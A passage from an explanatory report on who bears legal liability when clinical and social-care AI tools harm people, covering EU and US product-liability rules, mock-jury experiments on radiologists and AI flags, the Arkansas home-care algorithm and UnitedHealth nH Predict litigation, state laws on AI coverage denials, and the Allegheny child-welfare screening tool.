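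NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* recommends that buyers negotiate while the market favours them, and ask the developer for an indemnity, proof of adequate insurance and a promise that the disclaimers in its terms of use won't apply. The insurance matters because a bankrupt developer couldn't pay what it owed under the indemnity. A large hospital group may get these terms, but a small clinic or care agency that buys a standard subscription probably won't.

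### The new European rules on product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Tools already on sale by then stay under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make them new products in law.

The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results broken down by sex. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously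 malfunctioned in ordinary use.

The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty in proving it because of technical complexity. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption. In the chest-pain case, the figures for women and the two earlier misses might be enough to put the burden on the developer.

| | EU, under the new Directive | England | United States |
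|---|---|---|---|
| Is stand-alone software a product? | Yes. | Uncertain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods, and software supplied on its own may not qualify. | Courts differ, though some have recently allowed product claims over apps. |
| Help with proving a defect | Presumptions when evidence is missing or too complex. | Courts may draw inferences from missing records. | Varies by state. |
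| Access to the developer's documents | A court can order disclosure once a claim is plausible. | The parties must disclose relevant documents during a lawsuit. | Broad but expensive pre-trial discovery. |
| Effect of a regulator's approval | Does not prevent a claim. | Useful evidence for the developer, but no bar to a claim. | Can block some claims. |

American claimants already have wide access to documents, so the presumptions are the bigger difference between the two systems. The Directive also prevents developers from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. Developers can still defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence.

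The Directive deals with products, so national law still governs negligence claims against a nurse or a hospital. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but the European Commission withdrew it. A patient in an EU country may therefore find it easier to sue the developer than the hospital, even when the hospital's staffing did more to cause the harm.

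### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the system's reputation and its makers. The legal counterpart is a "liability sink", a person or organisation that bears liability for errors that others could have prevented. Tom Lawton and colleagues warned in 2024 that clinicians could become liability sinks for AI.

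Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, show how a clinic can expose its doctors to liability for decisions made largely by a tool. The clinic buys a tool that outperforms its doctors, reduces their job to approving its suggestions, and then gives them more patients because approval takes less time. The doctors soon accept almost every suggestion. If one harms a patient, the record names the doctor who approved it, although the clinic designed the work and a company designed the tool. Courts can divide damages among several defendants, but Giorgetti and colleagues fear that the doctor's share will exceed their actual part in the decision.

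Blame and damages can fall on different parties. The English triage nurse could lose a job or professional registration while the hospital pays any damages, which makes the nurse a moral crumple zone and the hospital the liability sink. In the United States, a self-employed doctor could be both. Protecting practitioners from lawsuits would do little for the nurse, who needs the regulator and employer to take working conditions into account.

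### What doctors, hospitals and companies want

The American Medical Association (AMA) took three positions in 2026 that are hard to reconcile. In June its delegates voted that AI should assist doctors under their oversight and not replace their judgement. In October an issue brief gave physicians, developers and care organisations distinct responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the association's argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and harm to patients when much of the tool's development and use is outside their control. The framework also targets indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

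In November the association went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended, Bettelheim reports. Manufacturers and vendors would be liable for the harm instead. Hospitals, insurers or vendors that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for errors it causes. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. One of the association's examples is a tool that recommends a plausible treatment from incomplete laboratory results that the doctor can't check.

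That example is a good argument for protection, but the phrase "as intended" could undermine the policy. Developers write the instructions, and if they tell doctors to verify every output, a doctor who accepted one without checking did not use the tool as intended and gets no protection. If courts read the phrase generously, a doctor who ignored obvious warning signs might escape liability. A better law would protect practitioners who could not reasonably have found the error, which is close to what negligence law already does. It could also create a presumption in the practitioner's favour when the employer required the tool and left no time to check its output.

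The June policy creates a further difficulty. Doctors who insist on the final say can fairly ask for protection from liability for errors that nobody could detect at the bedside, but they can't disclaim responsibility for the decision itself.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because buyers can't easily find flaws in an opaque product. This is only partly practical, since the developer of the triage tool can't learn which patients turned out to have heart attacks unless the hospital shares that information. AdvaMed, the American trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep using its current methods for devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. That objection has some merit for a scheduling aid, but very little for a tool that decides how long people with chest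 pain should wait.

Tanner reports that Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, speaking at a Newsweek conference in New York, described a "standoff" between hospitals and the companies that build the most advanced general models. They disagree over who will control agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps by themselves, and who will be responsible for them. Hospitals fear that an agent might leave their protected systems and expose patients' records. Anderson said that in most states the care provider is currently liable. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Like the licence in the Alabama case, this requirement places a professional between the software and the patient, which will be less realistic when an agent takes dozens of steps before anyone checks them.

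Experts also disagree about whom the courts will hold liable. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are coming to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do, but a lawyer interviewed by Medical Economics thought that physicians "bear the biggest risk". Hilbert was describing AI in general, and the Alabama decision suggests otherwise for care, so for now doctors have better reason to plan for the lawyer's view.

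### Should liability fall on whoever can best prevent the harm?

The American Medical Association has argued for years that liability should fall on those best suited to mitigate the risk. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the association, told TechNation that in many cases these are not the end users. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a similar proposal in 1970, that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

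In the chest-pain case, the answer depends on the period considered. On that evening alone, the nurse could have prevented the harm most cheaply, with one £20 tracing. Over a year and thousands of patients, the developer could have done more by publishing a table of results for men and women, and so could the hospital by acting on the first miss. A lawsuit concerns one patient on one evening, which draws attention to the last person who could have stepped in. To apply the principle fairly, a court has to ask who could have reduced the number of such cases, and that requires evidence about other patients.

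The principle also works poorly when one party bears all the liability, because preventing harm often requires two parties to act. A developer can disclose that its tool misses more women, but only the hospital can tell its nurses and give them time to respond. If only the developer were liable, the hospital would save money by keeping one nurse on triage, while the developer would have less reason to look for the weakness if only the hospital were liable.

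Even a perfect division of liability would not help a patient who can't find out who did what because she doesn't have the contract, the logs or the test results. It would be fairer to let her claim against the care organisation, which chose the tool and holds many of the records, and to let the organisation recover the developer's share. The legal scholar Phillip Morgan, whom Berz cites, has proposed a statutory form of vicarious liability for AI in England. A law of this kind could make a hospital liable for a program's errors much as it is for an employee's. In return, the law would need to protect hospitals by requiring developers to carry insurance and banning contract clauses that shift the developer's share back to the hospital.

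Some patients would still go without compensation if the law required proof of a careless mistake or a defective product. Berz suggests that no-fault schemes, which pay injured people without asking who was to blame, could suit limited areas where such proof is routinely impractical to obtain. New Zealand has compensated many medical injuries this way since the 1970s. If a well-tested tool missed a woman's heart attack even though everyone took reasonable care, such a scheme would help her. But it would also weaken the pressure on developers to improve their tools, unless each developer's contribution to the fund rose with the harm its tools caused.

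## How jurors judge a doctor who used or overruled an AI

When an American malpractice claim goes to trial, a jury usually decides whether the doctor met the standard of care. Few precedents show how AI might change that decision in a field like radiology, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026). Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

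### The missed bleed and the missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published one such experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* on 22 May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Of the 1,334 American adults in the study, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with permanent brain damage. The other 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer that killed the patient. Everyone then answered one question, quoted in Xi and Shroff's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025): "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff, the person suing.

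Within each case, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in what they said about AI:

| What participants read | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
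| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of participants siding with the plaintiff rose by 16.6 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 13.5 in the cancer case. When the AI missed the abnormality too, participants judged the radiologist about as they did without AI, and the small differences could be due to chance. So the software can weaken the defence of a radiologist who makes a mistake, but by itself it does little to help it.

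Some of this severity is reasonable, because a radiologist who misses a bleed after a warning had a chance to catch it that a radiologist working alone would not have had. But Bernstein, quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), attributes the severity to people's tendency to think that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

Radiologists had trouble with juries long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. Usually an expert points it out at the trial, but with AI, the record may show that the radiologist was warned when reading the image.

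### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

Two of the versions included an error rate. The false omission rate is the share of scans the AI cleared that contain the abnormality, and the false discovery rate is the share of scans it flagged that don't. For the invented chest-pain tool, these rates would be 0.7% and 81%.

In the brain-bleed case, both figures helped the radiologist substantially. Telling jurors that half the AI's flags were false cut the share siding with the plaintiff from 72.9% to 48.8%, which is not reliably different from the result with no AI. Telling them that only 1% of cleared scans were abnormal cut it from 50.0% to 34.0%. In the cancer case, the shares fell by only 5.6 and 7.1 points, and chance could easily explain either change with about 136 people in each group.

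Bernstein and colleagues suggest that reminding people that the AI is imperfect makes them more forgiving of a radiologist's perceptual mistakes. Each version may have a more specific explanation. If half of all flags are false, overruling one no longer looks reckless. If software that rarely misses a bleed missed this one, the bleed was probably hard to see, and a careful radiologist might have missed it too.

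The 50% figure is a weaker defence than participants thought, because it also means that half the flagged scans do show a bleed. That is a very good reason to look again before giving the patient a drug that could make the bleeding worse, and a plaintiff's lawyer would tell the jury so.

Lawyers could also argue about which figure applies, because the false discovery rate depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a program catches 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of scans without one. In a stroke unit where 100 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, it would flag 90 scans correctly and 90 wrongly, so half its flags would be false. In a general emergency department where 10 of 1,000 have a bleed, it would flag 9 correctly and 99 wrongly, so 92% would be false. A developer's published rate could therefore mislead jurors about the hospital where the mistake happened. The hospital's own figures,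 if it had collected them, would be better evidence.

### Reading the scan twice

The same group published a second experiment in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, varying how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. In both versions, the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

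Nearly 75% of participants thought that the radiologist who read the scan once failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice. The lower figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so a second reading may remove most of the extra blame for overruling the software.

The experiment didn't test why the second reading helped, and it can't separate the possible explanations. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may see two readings as careful judgement and a single one as passive deference to the machine. The point about deference is odd, because the radiologist who read the scan once had overruled the machine. Participants may have given credit for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. The experiment also didn't test a case in which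 both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed.

Many departments don't have time to read every scan twice. Radiologists could instead read each scan first and return to it only if the AI's result differs from theirs, which is when the reminder appeared in Liu and Wu's trial. They would need to record both readings, because jurors can't give credit for a reading they never hear about. In the experiment, the second reading improved the radiologist's defence but didn't help the patient, and whether this arrangement would find more bleeds is a separate question.

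### When the AI recommends a treatment

The earliest of these experiments was about treatment. In 2019 Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that the law gives doctors a reason to follow AI only when it recommends standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested that claim on American adults in March 2020, using a scenario from the 2019 article. An AI recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

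Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, report a repeat of the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults. Higher ratings mean a lower risk of liability:

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
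| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

The 2019 prediction was only half right. Doctors were safest when they gave the standard dose and the AI had recommended it. But when the AI had recommended the unusual dose, doctors who gave the standard one were no safer than those who followed the advice, and in 2020 they fared slightly worse.

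Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a replication, and they did find the same pattern, but the effect was smaller. Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting a standard recommendation shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. People may have become less impressed by AI in those three years, although the two studies also recruited participants through different companies.

German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 doctors from German university hospitals. Overall, the doctors were more lenient than the public, but they too gave a lower rating for rejecting standard advice (5.31) than for accepting it (6.03). Replacing jurors with experts might therefore reduce the penalty for rejecting standard advice without removing it.

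### Why people blame the clinician

In a survey of the American public and physicians, 66% of the public thought physicians should be held responsible for errors in care that involved medical AI, while 33% said the same of vendors and 23% of healthcare organisations. Most physicians (57%) agreed that physicians should be held responsible, but they were more likely than the public to hold vendors (44%) and organisations (29%) responsible too.

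Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, in a passage Bettelheim quotes, that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling how the technology is used. Patil adds in Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI* that the public expects doctors to have extraordinary mental and moral abilities, which the researchers call "superhumanization". Doctors therefore risk blame whether they wrongly ignore the AI or wrongly follow it.

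The article offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, but its point about control fits the chest-pain case. A juror can picture the nurse overruling the rating more easily than the decisions managers made months earlier. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), the researchers want organisations to take on more of the burden by giving doctors checklists for evaluating AI advice, tracking which advice turns out well, and letting doctors practise on simulated patients.

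Blame that people first place on the software may also shift to its user. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault in accidents involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company that deployed the system. The range reflects different methods of calculation.

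None of the four accidents involved a doctor, but in a hospital the user would often be a practitioner. The victim would be a patient, perhaps one who had left something out when she typed her symptoms into a chatbot. Some American states deny compensation to anyone who is even slightly at fault, so shifting a little of the blame to her could mean she receives nothing.

Jurors don't always favour companies, however. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, and a study in which people expected developers to pay more than users for harm caused by machines. Bernstein's participants couldn't express such views because they were asked only about the radiologist. A jury that could also find against the hospital or the developer might be more lenient with the radiologist.

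### Ordering the test anyway

These results give doctors a reason to follow the AI even when they believe it is wrong. Baird told Penn State that several biases push radiologists to go along with the software, since "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". A follow-up scan has almost no downside for the radiologist, while the patient has the worry and discomfort and someone else pays the bill. Doctors call it defensive medicine when a test or treatment is mainly meant to protect the doctor from a claim.

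Some extra tests are medically justified rather than defensive. In the stroke unit described above, the program flags 90 scans with a bleed and 90 without. Suppose the radiologist recognises 81 of the 90 bleeds and correctly clears the 90 scans without one. Of the 99 flagged scans that now look clear, 9 hide a bleed, or one in 11. Another scan or a colleague's opinion is plainly good medicine at those odds. With the same radiologist and program in the emergency department, about one in 110 of the flagged scans that look clear would hide a bleed. Rescanning all of those patients would expose many to radiation without benefit and delay the clot-dissolving drug for some who need it urgently.

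The radiologist's legal position is much the same in both places, because a jury sees only the patient whose bleed was missed. Error rates would help most in the emergency department, where 92% of flags are false and the pressure to rescan does the most harm.

*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) cites research finding that doctors already respond to the fear of lawsuits by ordering more tests, referring more patients to specialists and narrowing the work they take on. In interviews for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one physician worried that recording whether they had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation could affect their liability. Leaving out the reason for that decision would be a poor defence, since a note made at the time is often the best evidence that the doctor considered the recommendation. Neither paper measures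 how many extra tests doctors order because of AI.

These experiments don't show that doctors would be legally safer without AI, because they all begin after a patient has been harmed, and a good tool prevents some of that harm. Suppose that without AI, 100 missed bleeds would lead to trials and plaintiffs would win 56 of them, as in the first experiment. If plaintiffs won 73% of trials over bleeds the AI had flagged, the tool would need to prevent only about 23 of the 100 misses to keep radiologists from losing more trials than before.

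### From mock juries to real claims

Most malpractice claims settle before trial. Tobia and colleagues argue that the experiments are still useful because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. If a hospital's lawyers expect jurors to react badly to an ignored AI warning, they may offer more money. But settlements also depend on the cost of a trial, the doctor's wish to avoid publicity and insurance limits, none of which a mock jury measures.

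The percentages do not predict verdicts either. More than half of Bernstein's participants sided with the plaintiff even when there was no AI, but doctors win most of the American malpractice cases that juries decide. Real jurors hear from experts on both sides, and a defence expert could explain why competent radiologists miss some bleeds. The differences between versions are more trustworthy than the percentages, but expert evidence could change those differences too.

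Deliberation could make the effect of AI larger. If each juror has a 56.3% chance of favouring the plaintiff, a jury of twelve will start with a majority for the plaintiff about 56% of the time. If each juror's chance rises to 72.9%, that happens about 92% of the time. If the initial majority usually prevails, a change in individual opinion would produce a much larger change in verdicts. Discussion could also reduce the effect if one juror who knows how often such software raises false alarms persuades the rest.

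In England a judge decides medical negligence cases without a jury and has to give reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal. A judge may be as prone to hindsight bias as a juror, but would have to explain why a reasonable radiologist would have acted on the flag. A better experiment for American trials would have groups deliberate after hearing rival experts, and let them find against the hospital and the developer as well as the doctor.

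## Social care and insurance coverage decisions

Someone who loses home help or nursing-home coverage usually wants the care restored quickly, but a malpractice claim can take years and can bring only money. They may never meet the person who made the decision, because a state agency or insurer can decide from a form, a record or a score. Their main protections, which don't depend on proving negligence, are notice of the decision (ideally before it takes effect), reasons for it and a right of appeal.

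### How Arkansas set home-care hours

ARChoices is an Arkansas programme that pays for home care for people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. Its recipients are on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Until the end of 2015, nurses used their discretion to decide how many hours of help each person received with tasks such as washing and dressing. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set the hours instead. It sorted people into "resource utilization groups" by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Most people were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week.

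The new system cut care from 46 hours a week to 35 for Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with advanced dementia who could not leave her bed and relied on a feeding tube. It reduced the hours of 47% of the people in the programme, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the Arkansas Supreme Court recorded that another group of disabled people said they had lost an average of 43% of their hours. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software had also mishandled cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people, usually giving them too few.

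A nurse who thought the result was absurd could not change it. When the state asked whether it could award hours without the algorithm, a federal Medicaid official replied that it could not let nurses use their discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the state case, maintained that it could have gone back to doing exactly that. With no one inside the programme able to overrule the tool, people had to go to court:

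| When | Outcome | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | A federal judge ordered the state to restore Jacobs's hours until it explained the change in writing, with specific reasons. | Jacobs |
| February 2017 | A state judge temporarily stopped the state from cutting the plaintiffs' hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order in November. | Seven people |
| May 2018 | The same state judge barred the state from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule properly. | Everyone in the programme, about 8,800 people |
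| 2023 | The state settled a claim that it had cut care while people were appealing. | Three people |

The 2018 ruling, which helped the most people, was based on a flaw in the state's public notice. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the judge found that the notice the state published before adopting the rule had not described the nature and significance of the change. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate or carelessly built.

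A state can also get round such a ruling fairly easily, by publishing a better notice and adopting the same algorithm again, or by replacing it with something worse. Arkansas moved to a simpler system in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, written by the advocates who had defeated the first system, reports that the new one found 30% of participants ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. The advocates had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

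The three people in the 2023 settlement had appealed immediately and asked to keep their care in the meantime. The state cut it anyway, and they spent several months without help getting out of bed, cooking or using the bathroom. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that each of them received $120,000, four years after the first of them sued. Keeping their care in place during the appeals would have spared them those months and almost certainly cost the state less.

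### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023, which alleges that the company used an AI tool called nH Predict in place of doctors when deciding to end coverage. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65.

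The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that the tool estimates the patient's length of stay, likely recovery, amount of therapy, risk of returning to hospital, and need for help after leaving, and shows where similar patients went.

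The company says in its defence that nH Predict helps people plan and never denies care. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals. They may approve coverage but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's records against Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool.

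Even if all of this is true, the tool could still shorten stays. The company says coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review a patient's coverage, although the coordinators make the final choice. An earlier review gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projected length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a patient with a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, coordinators had more leeway in each case, but they still had a reason to treat the projection as a deadline.

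The evidence does not support the "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that those who did won about 90% of the time. On those figures, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, and nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower than 90%, but a company that loses nine in ten appeals has good reason to check the denials that patients didn't appeal.

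A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as the software, so the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone.

### A lawsuit about a promise

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. To judge whether the company kept that promise, the court doesn't have to decide whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation, so the estate doesn't have to prove a breach of the standard of care.

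The contract claims have also led to an order for the company to disclose internal records. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, what savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. The company must also identify the members of its internal AI review board. The court refused access to the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. That refusal matters less for these claims because records of targets and discipline would reveal more than the code about who actually made the decisions.

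No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors, and none has allowed the case to proceed as a class action on behalf of everyone affected. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for plans that did not provide the promised review. On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from recovering part of a price that a regulator has approved. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set deadlines of 31 December for requesting class certification and December 2027 for being ready for trial. In September the judge asked both sides to propose new dates, so the trial may come later.

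### Laws that require a clinician to decide denials

California addressed the issue more directly in 2024 with SB 1120, which its supporters called the Physicians Make Decisions Act. Health plans may use AI to review whether care is medically necessary, but the tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about other people. Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* explains that AI may not deny, delay or modify care on its own, and that a licensed physician or another professional competent in the relevant field must make the final decision.

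More than a dozen states now have rules on AI in coverage decisions, seven of which passed new laws in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The wording varies in ways that matter:

- **Nebraska** says that AI may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care.
- **Texas** forbids an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", but allows it for administration and fraud detection.
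- **Arizona** requires a health care provider to review the case independently before the insurer denies it.
- **Washington**, since June 2026, has let only licensed professionals refuse prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity, after they consider the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. Insurers must also review their AI tools periodically for accuracy.

The American Medical Association's *State legislative update* sets out the Nebraska and Texas rules, and the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) sets out the Arizona rule. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* describes Washington's law in detail.

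An insurer can easily satisfy a "sole basis" rule by adding a doctor who glances at each case. In a separate lawsuit, plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, doctors approved every denial without judging the individual cases. Arizona's requirement for an independent review is better, but an inspector could enforce it only with records of how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the software.

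These laws mostly restrict refusals and leave insurers free to automate approvals. This is sensible because a mistaken refusal can leave someone without care, and the insurer has a financial reason to overlook the mistake. A mistaken approval costs the insurer money, though it sometimes also exposes a patient to treatment they don't need.

State laws would have done little for Lokken, because the Medicare Act overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. Those plans are subject to federal guidance, which SB 1120 resembles, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024). KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* reports that a December 2025 executive order seeks to pre-empt most state regulation of AI, while Medicare is experimenting with AI in prior authorisation.

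### Why the check worked in Allegheny County

The best evidence that staff can catch a wrong score in ordinary work comes from child protection. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" a report, which sends an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, a tool has scored most reports from 1 to 20. It predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home or reported again, using public records on the children and adults involved, including earlier child-welfare cases, criminal justice records, use of public benefits and behavioural health. If the predicted risk of placement reaches 18, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in", though a worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

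For some time after the launch, a fault in the database queries returned zeros for some of this information, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done across 11,802 reports.

Workers screened in 66% of the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked only because of the fault. They were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Of the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then visited the families and offered services in more than half of the underrated cases and 15% of the rest, which suggests that the workers had recognised real problems.

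In this study, a score was wrong only if the model would have produced a different one from correct data. Even a correct score can be a poor prediction for a particular child. The 57% also means that most of the families the fault had moved into the mandatory group were investigated anyway. Some probably needed it for reasons that came up in the call. But the design of the check may have contributed, because workers needed permission to leave a high-scoring family alone but not to investigate a low-scoring one.

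De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did so well, but they suggest several reasons. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had learned to read those records before the tool existed. They also saw only a number without an explanation, and a plausible summary might have discouraged them from looking further.

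Access to the original records seems the most important of these, because it gave workers information the fault had not affected. Physicians in the Utah pilot judged renewals from what the AI had gathered, so missing data could mislead both the physicians and the AI. Arkansas nurses had met the people they assessed but had no authority to change the hours. The Allegheny workers had both the information and the authority. Their success may not last, because newer staff have never done the job without a score. A county could check this by comparing how often new and experienced workers overrule scores that later prove wrong.

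### When the AI writes the record

Scores and coverage decisions depend on written records, and in social work AI increasingly writes them. A mistake in a note can affect several later decisions. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues tried an AI note-taker with four social workers who visit older people at home in South Korea, where such notes help determine who is eligible for support. The social workers found that it brought up information they had missed in the interviews, so a good tool could also help people get support they would otherwise have been refused.

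Besides the invented suicidal thoughts, British social workers have found "gibberish" in transcripts, wrong names on a child's file, and an irrelevant passage about somebody's cat, according to Professional Social Work Magazine. Subtler problems may be harder to catch. Parker gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries. If a tool wrote that women "cope" where it wrote that men "need help", each note would look reasonable by itself, and a social worker would have to compare dozens to see the pattern.

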